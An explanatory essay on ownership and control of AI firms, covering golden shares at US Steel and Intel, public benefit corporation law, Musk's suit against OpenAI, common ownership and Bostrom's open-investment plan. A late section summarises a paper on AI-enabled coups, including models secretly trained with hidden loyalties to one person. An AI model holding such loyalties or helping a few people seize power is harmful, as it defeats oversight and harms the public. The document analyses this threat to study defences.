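A *golden share* lets its holder veto specified decisions, however little the share is worth. Britain used golden shares widely when it privatised companies in the 1980s. The government typically kept one £1 share that let it block anyone from buying more than 15% of the company. It often chose not to use this power. In 1989 it gave up its golden share in the carmaker Jaguar early so that Ford could buy the company.

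The European Court of Justice ruled against several special state powers over companies because they discouraged investors from other member states. In 2002 it struck down French powers over the oil company Elf-Aquitaine that let the government refuse large share purchases without precise criteria for doing so. In 2003 it ruled against Britain's powers over the airport operator BAA.

The court allowed Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. The minister could oppose only specific decisions about strategic assets, had to act within a strict time limit and had to give reasons that a court could review. The companies could otherwise act without prior approval.

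US Steel's golden share is much broader. Nippon Steel of Japan bought the company in June 2025 for nearly $15 billion, and the government's approval depended on a national security agreement. The golden share can't change hands and has no economic value, according to media reports cited by Cravath, a law firm. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* lists what requires consent:

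- changing the company's name, headquarters or legal home
- cutting planned investment, or closing plants before certain dates
- buying competing American businesses

The charter gives these vetoes to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. In November 2025 Trump delegated the vetoes to a Commerce official and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce lawyer, as the government's director (Trump, 2025).

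The government says it has not had to use the vetoes. A year after the purchase, Lutnick was asked whether they had influenced the company. He answered "a little bit" and described the policy as "noses in, fingers out" (CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*). He said that when US Steel considers cuts, officials talk to it about growing instead. US Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, denied Trump's claim to have vetoed the closure of a plant in Illinois, but accepted that he would need approval to close one (CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*).

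A count of formal vetoes would underestimate the government's power, because managers who expect a refusal may never propose a closure. Workers may welcome that, but they didn't negotiate the terms, and their union said it still didn't know key parts of the deal when it closed, according to Bloomberg Government (2025).

Chinese state bodies have gained board seats by buying tiny stakes in companies. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. State investors acquired a similar stake in a subsidiary of the social network Weibo. The state's director can't win a vote alone, but the other two have good reason to listen to someone with a direct connection to the officials who regulate the business.

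### Intel: nearly 10%, and a promise to vote with the board

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. Intel called this an $8.9 billion investment at $20.47 a share, but the money came from government awards that Intel had already won. Earlier grants of $2.2 billion brought the total public money to $11.1 billion. The government got no board seat and promised to vote as Intel's board recommended, with limited exceptions.

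A passive stake still affects control. If all shares vote and 9.9% always support the board, investors who want to defeat it need about 55.5% of the remaining votes instead of just over 50%. The exceptions to the U.S. government's promise to vote with Intel's board include a potentially broad one for votes that could harm the company's relationship with Washington, according to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*.

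The government also received a warrant for about 241 million more shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51% within five years. At Intel's share price of $62.54 on 1 December 2026, the government would gain about $10 billion from using the warrant, at the other shareholders' expense. Intel's board therefore has a strong financial reason not to sell the factories, even though the government can't order it to keep them.

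Court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit show how Intel came to accept the deal. On 7 August Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump four days later, and Trump then praised him. On 18 August Shapiro (apparently the same lawyer who became US Steel's director) told Intel's finance chief not to mistake the offer for a negotiation. He said the board could refuse, but that this would have consequences he couldn't predict (Stan 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*). The board's minutes called the terms unattractive as they stood. The directors approved the deal two days later.

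The shareholder calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and got the grants released sooner. Commerce argues that the law on chip subsidies gives it discretion over the terms. A federal court set a hearing for 10 December 2026.

The government has a large paper gain, though the amount has changed quickly. The values below count all 433.3 million shares in the agreement.

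| Date | Share price | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (agreed price) | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $142.35 | $61.7 billion |
| 30 October 2026 | $65.76 | $28.5 billion |
| 1 December 2026 | $62.54 | $27.1 billion |

The June and December figures come from Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), an opinion column, and the October ones from The Vanguard USA (2026). The figures probably overstate what the government has received so far. Kasanmascheff reports that Intel issued about 275 million shares at closing and put the rest in a pool, from which it releases shares as it is paid for work on secure chips. It released about 24 million in the first nine months of 2026. Those roughly 300 million shares would have been worth about $19 billion on 1 December.

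The public also gave up some of its grant terms in exchange for Intel stock. Intel and the Commerce Department dropped the construction and production targets attached to the accelerated grants, as well as the government's right to reclaim money or share in profits under the earlier grant.

No public evidence shows that the stake has changed a particular business decision at Intel. The government can also influence a chipmaker without owning shares. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after forcing him out. Nvidia said that input from senior officials had reassured it about national security, while Trump said he had persuaded the board. The demand for Tan's resignation at Intel also came before the government owned any shares.

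The government had a clearer plan to exit its earlier stake in General Motors. It put nearly $50 billion into the carmaker after the 2008 financial crisis for about 60% of the stock and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold, according to OPB (2025). The Obama administration had sold all the shares by the end of 2013. It promised to stay out of daily management, but individual politicians still lobbied the company. In 2009, Representative Barney Frank persuaded General Motors to postpone closing a parts warehouse in his Massachusetts district.

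### Does state ownership make companies worse?

State-owned companies have usually been less efficient than private ones, though the gap varies considerably. *From State to Market* (2001), by the economists William Megginson and Jeffry Netter, reviewed dozens of studies of privatisation. Most found that companies became more profitable and efficient after governments sold them, while the effect on jobs was mixed.

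Governments tend to sell their healthiest companies first, and they often open the market to competitors at the same time, so these studies can't show that private ownership caused all of the improvement. Estrin, Hanousek, Kočenda and Svejnar (2009) reviewed the evidence from former communist countries and found that companies improved most under foreign owners, while domestic private owners had smaller and less reliable effects.

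Research on banks gives more direct evidence of political interference. Serdar Dinç (2005) found that government-owned banks in emerging markets increased their lending in election years by about 11% of their loans, relative to private banks. Paola Sapienza (2004) studied individual loans in Italy and found that state-owned banks charged similar companies lower interest rates than private banks did. The discount was larger where the party connected to the bank was stronger. A state with shares in an AI firm might similarly press it to build a data centre in a marginal constituency or sell cheap computing to a favoured company.

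These studies mostly concern companies that governments controlled. Small stakes have a better record in Brazil. Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio (2013) found that stakes bought by the state development bank helped companies invest and earn more when they had trouble raising money elsewhere. But minority stakes could still together give the government control. In 2011 Brazil's government used the votes of the development bank and state-linked pension funds to push out Roger Agnelli, the head of the mining company Vale.

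The leading AI firms have raised very large sums privately, so the main benefit found in Brazil would probably be small for them.

### Which rules kept politicians at a distance?

State shareholding worked best where the rules limited the state's votes, separated its role as owner from its role as regulator, or made officials justify a veto. The proposals for a public stake in AI firms include few of these safeguards.

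| Rule | Where a government used it | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's proposed fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on votes in each company | Norway's wealth fund, at 10% | No; the public gets half | Left open |
| Separate owner and regulator | Equinor | Partly; a commission votes the shares, but the president appoints it | Left open |
| Narrow vetoes that a court can review | Belgium's gas companies | No; the commission can vote on anything shareholders decide | None proposed |
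| Money spread over many companies | Norway and Alaska | No; the stake is in AI companies | Yes |

Sanders's commissioners would have some protection that US Steel's managers lack, because the president couldn't dismiss them at will. But Norway's fund came under pressure over one company even though it owned only small stakes. A commission with half the votes in every large AI firm would come under far more pressure.

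In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) proposes rules closer to Norway's. A separate fund, rather than a ministry that regulates or buys AI, would hold any public stake. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and any directors it chose would be independent and have a narrow financial task. The company would get no exemption from competition or safety law and no automatic rescue.

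These rules would keep politicians out of an AI firm fairly well, but they'd also stop the public from using its shares to do much about safety. Suppose the testers at Larch, the imaginary AI company from the first section, want four more months before a release. A fund with suspended votes can't help them. A commission with half the votes might impose the delay, but it could also use those votes to choose the chief executive or the site of the next data centre.

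A veto like Belgium's might be a better compromise. Larch would have to notify the government before releasing its most capable models. Officials would have perhaps 30 days to object, and only on published safety grounds. Larch could appeal to a court. The government would have no claim on the profits, so it would lose no dividends by objecting. The government wouldn't need a share for this, since Congress could give a regulator the same power over every developer, including those whose owners would never agree to a golden share.

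## Who can enforce these arrangements?

Members of the public can't sue over most of AI firms' promises to benefit humanity. Shareholders can sue over some of them if they own enough stock, and state attorneys general can sue charities on the public's behalf. But the people who control a firm can sometimes avoid a lawsuit by changing its charter.

| Promise | Who can go to court | Who can replace the people responsible |
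|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's duty to balance profit and public benefit | Holders of $2 million of its stock | The trust and the founders |
| OpenAI's duty to do the same | Holders of 2% of its stock | OpenAI Foundation |
| The OpenAI Foundation's charitable mission | Attorneys general, perhaps a dissenting director | The Foundation's own board |
| The purpose of Anthropic's trust | Anthropic and some large shareholders, under rules announced in 2023 | The trustees |
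| The duties of SpaceX's, Meta's and Alphabet's directors | Shareholders, within limits set by state law | The founders |
| The Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80% of their holdings | Probably nobody | Nobody |

### A duty the public can't enforce

The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have to balance profit with the public's interests, but under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they owe the public no duty.

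Suppose Larch, the imaginary AI company from the first section, is a PBC. Its testers ask for four more months, but the board releases the model immediately. Anyone the model harms can't sue the directors for striking the wrong balance. They could still sue Larch for negligence, as they could any company, but only after the harm and only if they could prove the model caused it.

Shareholders can sue over the balance, but they would probably lose. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. A board that read the testers' report and discussed it for an hour would probably meet that standard. Owning shares doesn't count as a conflict unless it would at an ordinary company, so founders with billions of dollars at stake can usually vote on a delay.

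Directors are also unlikely to owe damages. Delaware lets a charter free them from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A director who has no conflict of interest and gets the balance wrong has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. A successful plaintiff might therefore get a court order against the decision but no money from the directors.

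The same rules protect a cautious board from investors who wanted an earlier release. The PBC form therefore gives directors considerable freedom to give up profit for safety, with very little obligation to do so.

### How much stock does a lawsuit take?

Anthropic's listing made it much easier for its shareholders to sue. Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of its stock, whichever is less. At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $22 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders would need about $25 billion of stock at its November valuation.

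Open Casebook notes that shareholders in an ordinary Delaware company need no minimum holding to bring a *derivative suit*, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. The PBC threshold once applied only to derivative suits, according to the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019). It now applies to every suit over the balancing duty, so a small shareholder can't avoid it by suing in her own name.

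Most investors have little reason to demand a delay that would cost them money. But some former Anthropic employees hold more than $2 million of stock, and charities that receive shares from staff may too. They could sue for more caution if they could find out what the board had done. A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but its board chooses the objectives and the measures. The report doesn't have to be public or certified by a third party unless the charter or bylaws require it.

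### Attorneys general and charities

The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so state attorneys general are the main enforcers of its mission. American courts generally don't give members of the public *standing*, the right to bring a case, against a charity. If everyone who might benefit could sue, a charity that serves all of humanity could spend its money defending lawsuits. Donors usually lack standing too, unless they reserved a right when they made the gift.

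A charity's own directors can often sue. In 1964 California's Supreme Court let a minority of the trustees of an osteopathic medical college challenge the majority's plan to change what it taught. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two OpenAI Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board, might have a similar right, although the Foundation is incorporated in Delaware, not California. The other nine directors can outvote them, so they may only be able to win a dispute in court.

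An attorney general can demand documents and, in California, generally has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. But the office has a small staff to supervise many charities, and most attorneys general have to win elections. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also negotiated the terms of OpenAI's restructuring, so they may be reluctant to conclude later that they settled for too little.

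### A trust with no beneficiaries

The beneficiaries of a private trust normally enforce it. In 1805 an English court refused to uphold a gift that the Bishop of Durham was to spend on whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" he chose, because nobody could ask a court to make him carry it out. Delaware now allows a trust with a purpose but no beneficiaries. The trust document can name somebody to enforce the trust, and if it doesn't, the state's Court of Chancery can appoint someone.

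Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that it could enforce the trust's terms, as could groups of shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough. The company is an odd choice of enforcer, since the trustees are supposed to supervise it.

Outsiders would find it hard even to know whether the trustees had broken the terms. Shortly before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that the trust agreement wasn't public and that the trust had no duty to publish filings. Anthropic's charter then let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tied board vote. One of the trust's four board seats was empty, so he would have decided any three-to-three split. The public could not make the trustees fill the seat.

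### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the most serious attempt by a private person to enforce OpenAI's founding promises. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years. He sued in state court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in federal court that August.

Musk claimed that OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business, and that Microsoft had helped. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted more than $130 billion paid back to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the restructuring undone.

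The three-week trial took place in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk testified that he had been a "fool" to give a start-up free funding. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his gifts came with no commitment that it would remain a nonprofit, and that he had pushed for a for-profit arm and tried to control it. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, which had created a lot of value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

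The jury decided the case on timing. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He sued in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022, as IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports. The cut-off for the claim against Microsoft was November 2021, because Musk added Microsoft to the case in November 2024.

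Musk said he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court doesn't appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. The appeal that IBTimes Australia reported in July is from a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

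The court dismissed Musk's suit against OpenAI because he sued too late. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* notes that the court didn't have to examine fully whether OpenAI broke its founding commitments. It also didn't settle whether the nonprofit received a fair price in the 2025 recapitalisation. The dismissal supports neither OpenAI's lawyer, who said the verdict confirmed that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor, nor Musk, who said there was "no question" that the defendants had stolen a charity.

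Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when an organisation changes gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, took Microsoft's money over several years and removed the profit caps in 2025. A donor who sued in 2019 would have had little harm to show, and one who waited to see the outcome could have lost the right to sue. Few donors could have paid for such a case, and the one who did owned a competing company.

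### What can a controlled company skip?

Nasdaq treats a company as controlled if one person, group or company has more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company doesn't need a majority-independent board, an independent pay committee or independent control of nominations. It must still have an independent audit committee and disclose which exemptions it uses.

SpaceX qualifies because of Musk's votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* attributes Anthropic's status to the trust's power over the board, while Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's newsletter, attributes it to the founders' Class F share. If the founders' share ends, Anthropic can keep using the exemptions only if its status depends on the trust.

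At Anthropic, the exemption for nominations lets Daniela Amodei, the company's president and one of its founders, sit on the nominating committee. The trust needs that committee's consent to appoint or remove one of its four directors, so she has a say in whether the trust can replace a majority of the board. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis warns in Boston 25 News that the trust may be unable to replace a majority.

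### SpaceX under Texas law

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, shortly after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's multibillion-dollar pay package at Tesla. Richard Tornetta, the shareholder who brought that case, owned just nine Tesla shares when he sued, but he was able to get a full trial. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025.

A small shareholder might not be able to bring a derivative suit against a listed Texas company. A 2025 law lets these companies set a minimum shareholding for such suits, as high as 3% of their stock. At SpaceX's listing value, 3% is about $53 billion. Listed Texas companies can also require shareholders to bring disputes over internal affairs in Texas courts and to give up their right to a jury trial. SpaceX's charter and bylaws determine how far it uses these powers.

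A high threshold would matter most for deals in which Musk is on both sides, such as SpaceX's purchase of xAI. Outside shareholders can't outvote him, so a lawsuit is their main protection if he sets an unfair price. Delaware has also made such suits harder, because since 2025 its law has protected many deals with a controlling shareholder if either an independent committee or the other shareholders approve them.

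### What does a listing add?

A listed company must publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter, and it must report major events promptly. It must also disclose its executives' pay and its deals with insiders. Private companies such as OpenAI can keep most of this secret.

Anthropic's preliminary prospectus had nearly 100 pages on risks, according to the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). In it, the company warned that advanced AI could pose existential risks and that it might not achieve its public purpose. The company also warned that shareholders might find it difficult to replace directors and managers, according to *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026).

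The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews a prospectus before the shares go on sale. Legal 500 compared Anthropic's seven drafts and found that the company had removed a claim about the fastest business adoption of any technology in history by the public version. It infers that the SEC's staff objected, though their letters weren't yet public. The SEC reviews what a company discloses, but it doesn't judge whether the shares are a good investment or whether the company is safe.

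Buyers can sue if the *registration statement*, the filing that contains the prospectus, has an important falsehood or omission. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, while its directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing they investigated properly. Suppose Larch lists at $100 a share and states in the filing that every model gets four months of testing, but its latest model got four weeks. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold at $70 after the truth came out could claim up to $30,000, minus any part of the fall that had another cause. For false statements in later speeches or reports, investors must usually prove that whoever made them knew they were false or was reckless.

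This gives a company a reason to tell the truth about safety, but the money goes to investors who lost money. If Larch's share price rises despite the false statement, its investors have no loss to recover. A buyer of shares also can't easily claim to have been misled about a risk the company disclosed, so Anthropic's warnings protect the company as well as inform the public.

Companies may also be able to keep some of these claims out of court. In September 2025 the SEC said it would let companies list even if their rules send investors' claims to private arbitration.

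Gadinis told Boston 25 News that the incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as Anthropic's other safeguards. That seems plausible, because anyone can read a public filing, but only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty.

### Changing a promise without breaking it

A company that removes a promise from its charter by the correct procedure can then do what the promise forbade. xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped that status by May 2024, according to CNBC. Existing companies can also adopt benefit status, as the software company Veeva did when it became a public benefit corporation in 2021, eight years after it listed.

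Delaware has made it easier for a PBC to drop its public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) subchapter, this took two-thirds of the votes. The state removed that rule in 2020, so a simple majority is now enough once the board has proposed the change, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

Anthropic's seven founders cast about 61% of the general votes when they agree. That is enough to remove the public benefit provisions from the charter under today's default rule, though it would not have been under the old one. The trust's directors could refuse to propose the change, and Anthropic's charter may set a higher bar. KSL reports that directors would have to follow the provisions even if the trust's share passed to someone who didn't care about the mission. This duty would end if the provisions were removed.

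Founders who strengthen their control after their company goes public risk a lawsuit. Legal 500 reports that Cloudflare, an internet services company, faces one in Delaware because its founders tried to gain special control seven years after it went public. Meta faces another over a share restructuring meant to preserve Zuckerberg's control.

Anthropic's founders got their founder share before the public could buy stock. The company's first draft prospectus had no such share, and the main special control was the trust's power to elect most of the board. A later draft added the founder share, which carries 50.1% of the votes. Investors who bought at the listing had notice of it, and the people the trust is supposed to protect had no vote on the change.

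## Does spreading ownership spread power?

Spreading an AI firm's shares among more people spreads its profits but often leaves power over the firm where it was. When shareholders are scattered, managers usually end up in charge. Fund managers cast votes for millions of savers, often at several competing firms. A government can also put heavy pressure on a company without owning any of it, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic in 2026.

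### Who runs a company with half a million owners?

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that as ownership spreads, control passes to managers. The telephone company AT&T had more than 500,000 shareholders around 1930, and the largest of them owned less than 1% of the company. Berle and Means sorted the 200 largest American companies outside finance by who controlled them.

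| Who had control, around 1930 | Share of the companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 44% | 58% |
| Holders using a legal device, such as non-voting stock | 21% | 22% |
| A large minority shareholder | 23% | 14% |
| A sole or majority owner | 11% | 6% |

Microsoft would probably belong in the first row today, and Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX in the second.

Managers kept control through the proxy form. Each year they asked shareholders to sign over their votes to a committee the managers had picked, which then elected the directors. A board that owned almost no stock could renew itself this way for decades.

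Small shareholders also had little reason to resist. Suppose a better chief executive would add $100 million to the value of Larch, the imaginary AI company from the first section. A campaign to install her would cost $5 million and have an even chance of success. The shareholders' combined expected gain is $50 million, so only someone with more than 10% of the shares would expect to profit from paying for the campaign alone.

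Berle and Means probably overstated how scattered shareholders are, at least for more recent decades. The economist Clifford Holderness found in 2009 that 96% of a sample of listed American companies had at least one shareholder with 5% or more. Takeovers also put some pressure on managers. But a 5% stake in a trillion-dollar company costs $50 billion, so few investors could buy one in a large AI firm.

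### Did index funds change that?

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as 500 of the largest American ones. The fund's manager normally casts the votes, so much of the voting power that Berle and Means saw scattered is concentrated again. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about 25% of the votes in those 500 companies. He compares this to a democracy, where citizens also delegate their power to a few people.

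Savers have less choice than voters, though. A saver who dislikes how one fund votes can move to another, but most people choose a fund for its low fees, and the new fund would own the same companies.

Index fund managers also gain little by challenging a board, as Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019). If a fund has a $10 billion stake in a company and better supervision raises its value by 1%, the savers gain $100 million. A manager who charges 0.05% a year earns only $50,000 more annually, which wouldn't pay for one analyst.

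Index funds can still decide the outcome when another shareholder challenges management. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm that owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, won three of Exxon's twelve board seats with support from the big fund managers. A similar campaign could work at Microsoft, but the founders' votes would defeat it at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX.

### One owner, several rivals

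An investor who owns part of two competing companies may not want them to compete hard, because one company's gain is partly the other's loss. Economists call this *common ownership*. In the standard model, a company's managers maximise its own profit plus a fraction λ of its rival's profit. For company 1 and its rival, company 2,

λ = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *γ*<sub>*i*1</sub>*β*<sub>*i*2</sub> / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *γ*<sub>*i*1</sub>*β*<sub>*i*1</sub>,

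where *β* is each investor's share of the equity in a company and *γ* is their share of control. Managers give more weight to the rival's profit when the people who control their own company own a lot of the rival.

Suppose a fund owns 10% each of Larch and its only competitor, each share has one vote, and the two firms split the market equally. The usual measure of market concentration sums the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, which gives 5,000 here and 10,000 for a monopoly. The last column adjusts that measure for common ownership.

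| Who owns the other 90% of each firm | λ | Adjusted concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of tiny shareholders | About 1 | About 10,000 |
| One separate 10% holder, and tiny shareholders | 0.5 | 7,500 |
| A separate founder with 45%, and tiny shareholders | 0.05 | About 5,200 |

In this model, spreading each firm's shares more widely makes the two firms behave more like a monopoly, because no other holder has enough votes to outweigh the shared fund. Founders who do have enough votes keep the rivals independent. But the table also shows how extreme the model is, since the model treats a fund with 10% of the votes as if it ran the company whenever the other holders are small.

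In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested whether common ownership reduces competition among US airlines. They compared ticket prices on individual routes from 2001 to 2014. Accounting for common ownership raised measured market concentration by about ten times the increase that antitrust authorities presumed likely to strengthen market power. They estimated that common ownership raised fares by about 3% to 7%. To better isolate cause and effect, they looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, a rival fund manager. Fares rose more on routes where the merger would have increased common ownership most.

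Critics questioned the measure, which combines investors' stakes with airlines' market shares. An airline's market share can change for the same reasons as its fares, such as a rise in demand. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) found that the link with fares came from the market shares and not from who owned or controlled the airlines. Several airlines also went bankrupt in those years, and their shareholders had little control during the bankruptcies. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson (2021) found that breakfast cereal prices were more consistent with companies maximizing only their own profits than with companies taking their shared owners' other holdings into account.

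It's also unclear how a fund manager would get an airline to raise a fare. Miguel Antón and colleagues (2023) suggest that the fund manager doesn't need to ask. They found that top managers' pay depends less on their own company's performance where common ownership is higher, so those managers may compete less hard. The airline result looks too uncertain to rely on heavily, but the concern is more serious in AI, where some shared owners, such as Microsoft, are active business partners.

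Weaker competition could also make a cautious decision cheaper. If Larch waits four months for its testers, it might lose $100 million of profit, of which $80 million goes to its rival. The delay effectively costs $60 million at λ = 0.5, but only $20 million at λ = 1. But the same owners could also use the weaker competition to raise prices, and anyone who wanted to influence both labs would have to persuade only one fund.

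### Bostrom's plan for open investment

Bostrom asks who should own the company that builds AGI. His answer, which he calls *open global investment*, is that AGI should come from ordinary companies whose shares people all over the world can buy. He thinks the present system already comes fairly close. His most detailed example has a single American firm, AGI Corp:

1. AGI Corp lists its shares. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments buy them, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for each country.
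2. It issues three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. Anyone can buy the one-vote shares. The others might be only for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some of the 1,000-vote shares going to founders.
3. The US government keeps its power to regulate. It can ban a product, halt the development of more advanced models and vet technical staff.
4. It gives up, as far as it can, the power to take over the company. It promises not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell.
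5. The company puts some data centres abroad, so that breaking those promises would gain the government less.

Bostrom suggests that data centres could shut down unless enough foreign countries regularly sent them a signed message. In the single-company version, the government could hold back competitors and let AGI Corp buy them. He doesn't choose between one company and several.

Bostrom prefers this to a state project like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, partly because a state project would leave out more people. He compares the two using the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. If a fraction *q* of people share something equally and the rest get nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *q*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project they all owned equally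 would have a coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's stock ownership is about 0.90 to 0.92, the same as if 8% to 10% of people shared all stocks equally.

He also argues that powerful people who own shares have a reason to defend the company against seizure, and that rival countries can invest in it instead of racing against it or sabotaging it. He adds that the law of companies and property is much better tested than any new international body would be, and that the company and the government would both have significant power over the technology, whereas the government would run a state project alone. Congress barely supervised the Manhattan Project, for example, and Harry Truman didn't know about it until he became president.

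### Who gets left out?

Bostrom's inequality figures describe the spread of money much better than the spread of votes. If one share in every 1,000 had 1,000 votes and the rest had one each, the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would outvote all the other shareholders. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be widespread too. But so far AI firms have spread their profits much more widely than their votes. SpaceX and Anthropic have both listed since he wrote the paper, and insiders at both kept a majority of the general votes.

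Bostrom's estimate also assumes that AGI Corp's shares would be spread like the world's stocks as a whole, which early holders make unlikely. If Larch's first investors paid $1 a share, the public pays $100 at the listing, and the price then doubles, the public has doubled its money and the first investors have multiplied theirs by 200. A right to buy at the market price spreads only the gains that come later. Bostrom's protections against seizure would also secure the early holders' fortunes, including those of people who some critics think made AI more dangerous by starting the race. A government could tax very large gains and still follow his model, as long as the tax stopped short of confiscation.

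People without savings couldn't buy shares. Bostrom calls this unfortunate but asks what the realistic alternative is, since a poor person abroad would have even less say over an American state project. That comparison is reasonable, but it sets an undemanding standard. Governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for those who can't, and taxes would spread some of the profit. Bostrom also considers a future so rich that one slightly generous owner could provide for everyone, then gives several reasons why it might not happen. Even if it did, the people who depended on that owner's generosity would have no power over the owner.

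Giving powerful people shares has the same drawback as a public stake, because they would have a reason to oppose a safety rule that cut the company's profits.

### A seizure of power with fewer accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that AI could let a few people seize control of a country. Anyone who tries this today needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that took over these people's jobs could obey one person.

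If a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%. If AI replaces 90 of them, that chance rises to 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Real refusals aren't independent, because people talk to and copy each other, but needing fewer people would still remove a large obstacle.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to him. Somebody could secretly train models to serve one person, and those models might pass on the loyalty as they helped build their successors. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

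Ownership rules help most when the person plotting to seize power runs an AI firm. A board he doesn't control can dismiss him, so a charter should not give one person enough votes to overrule everyone else. Musk has that many votes at SpaceX, while Anthropic's design does better. If the plotter is a head of state, the firms' independence from the government matters more, because a president who could choose every lab's directors would need fewer people to cooperate. Sole access to frontier AI would be less likely if several strong labs had separate owners, which is a good argument against Bostrom's single-company version.

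None of these rules can reveal a hidden loyalty inside a model, and a plot could succeed before the next board meeting. Davidson and his colleagues therefore recommend checks inside the labs, such as audits for hidden loyalties and security that stops even senior staff from tampering with models. They want several groups to have access to the most powerful systems. They also advise governments to buy military AI from more than one developer.

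### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US military began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September, the Pentagon demanded to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says in its court petition that it then dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic also refused to allow Claude to be used for weapons development and battlefield management (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

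In March 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department. Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court.

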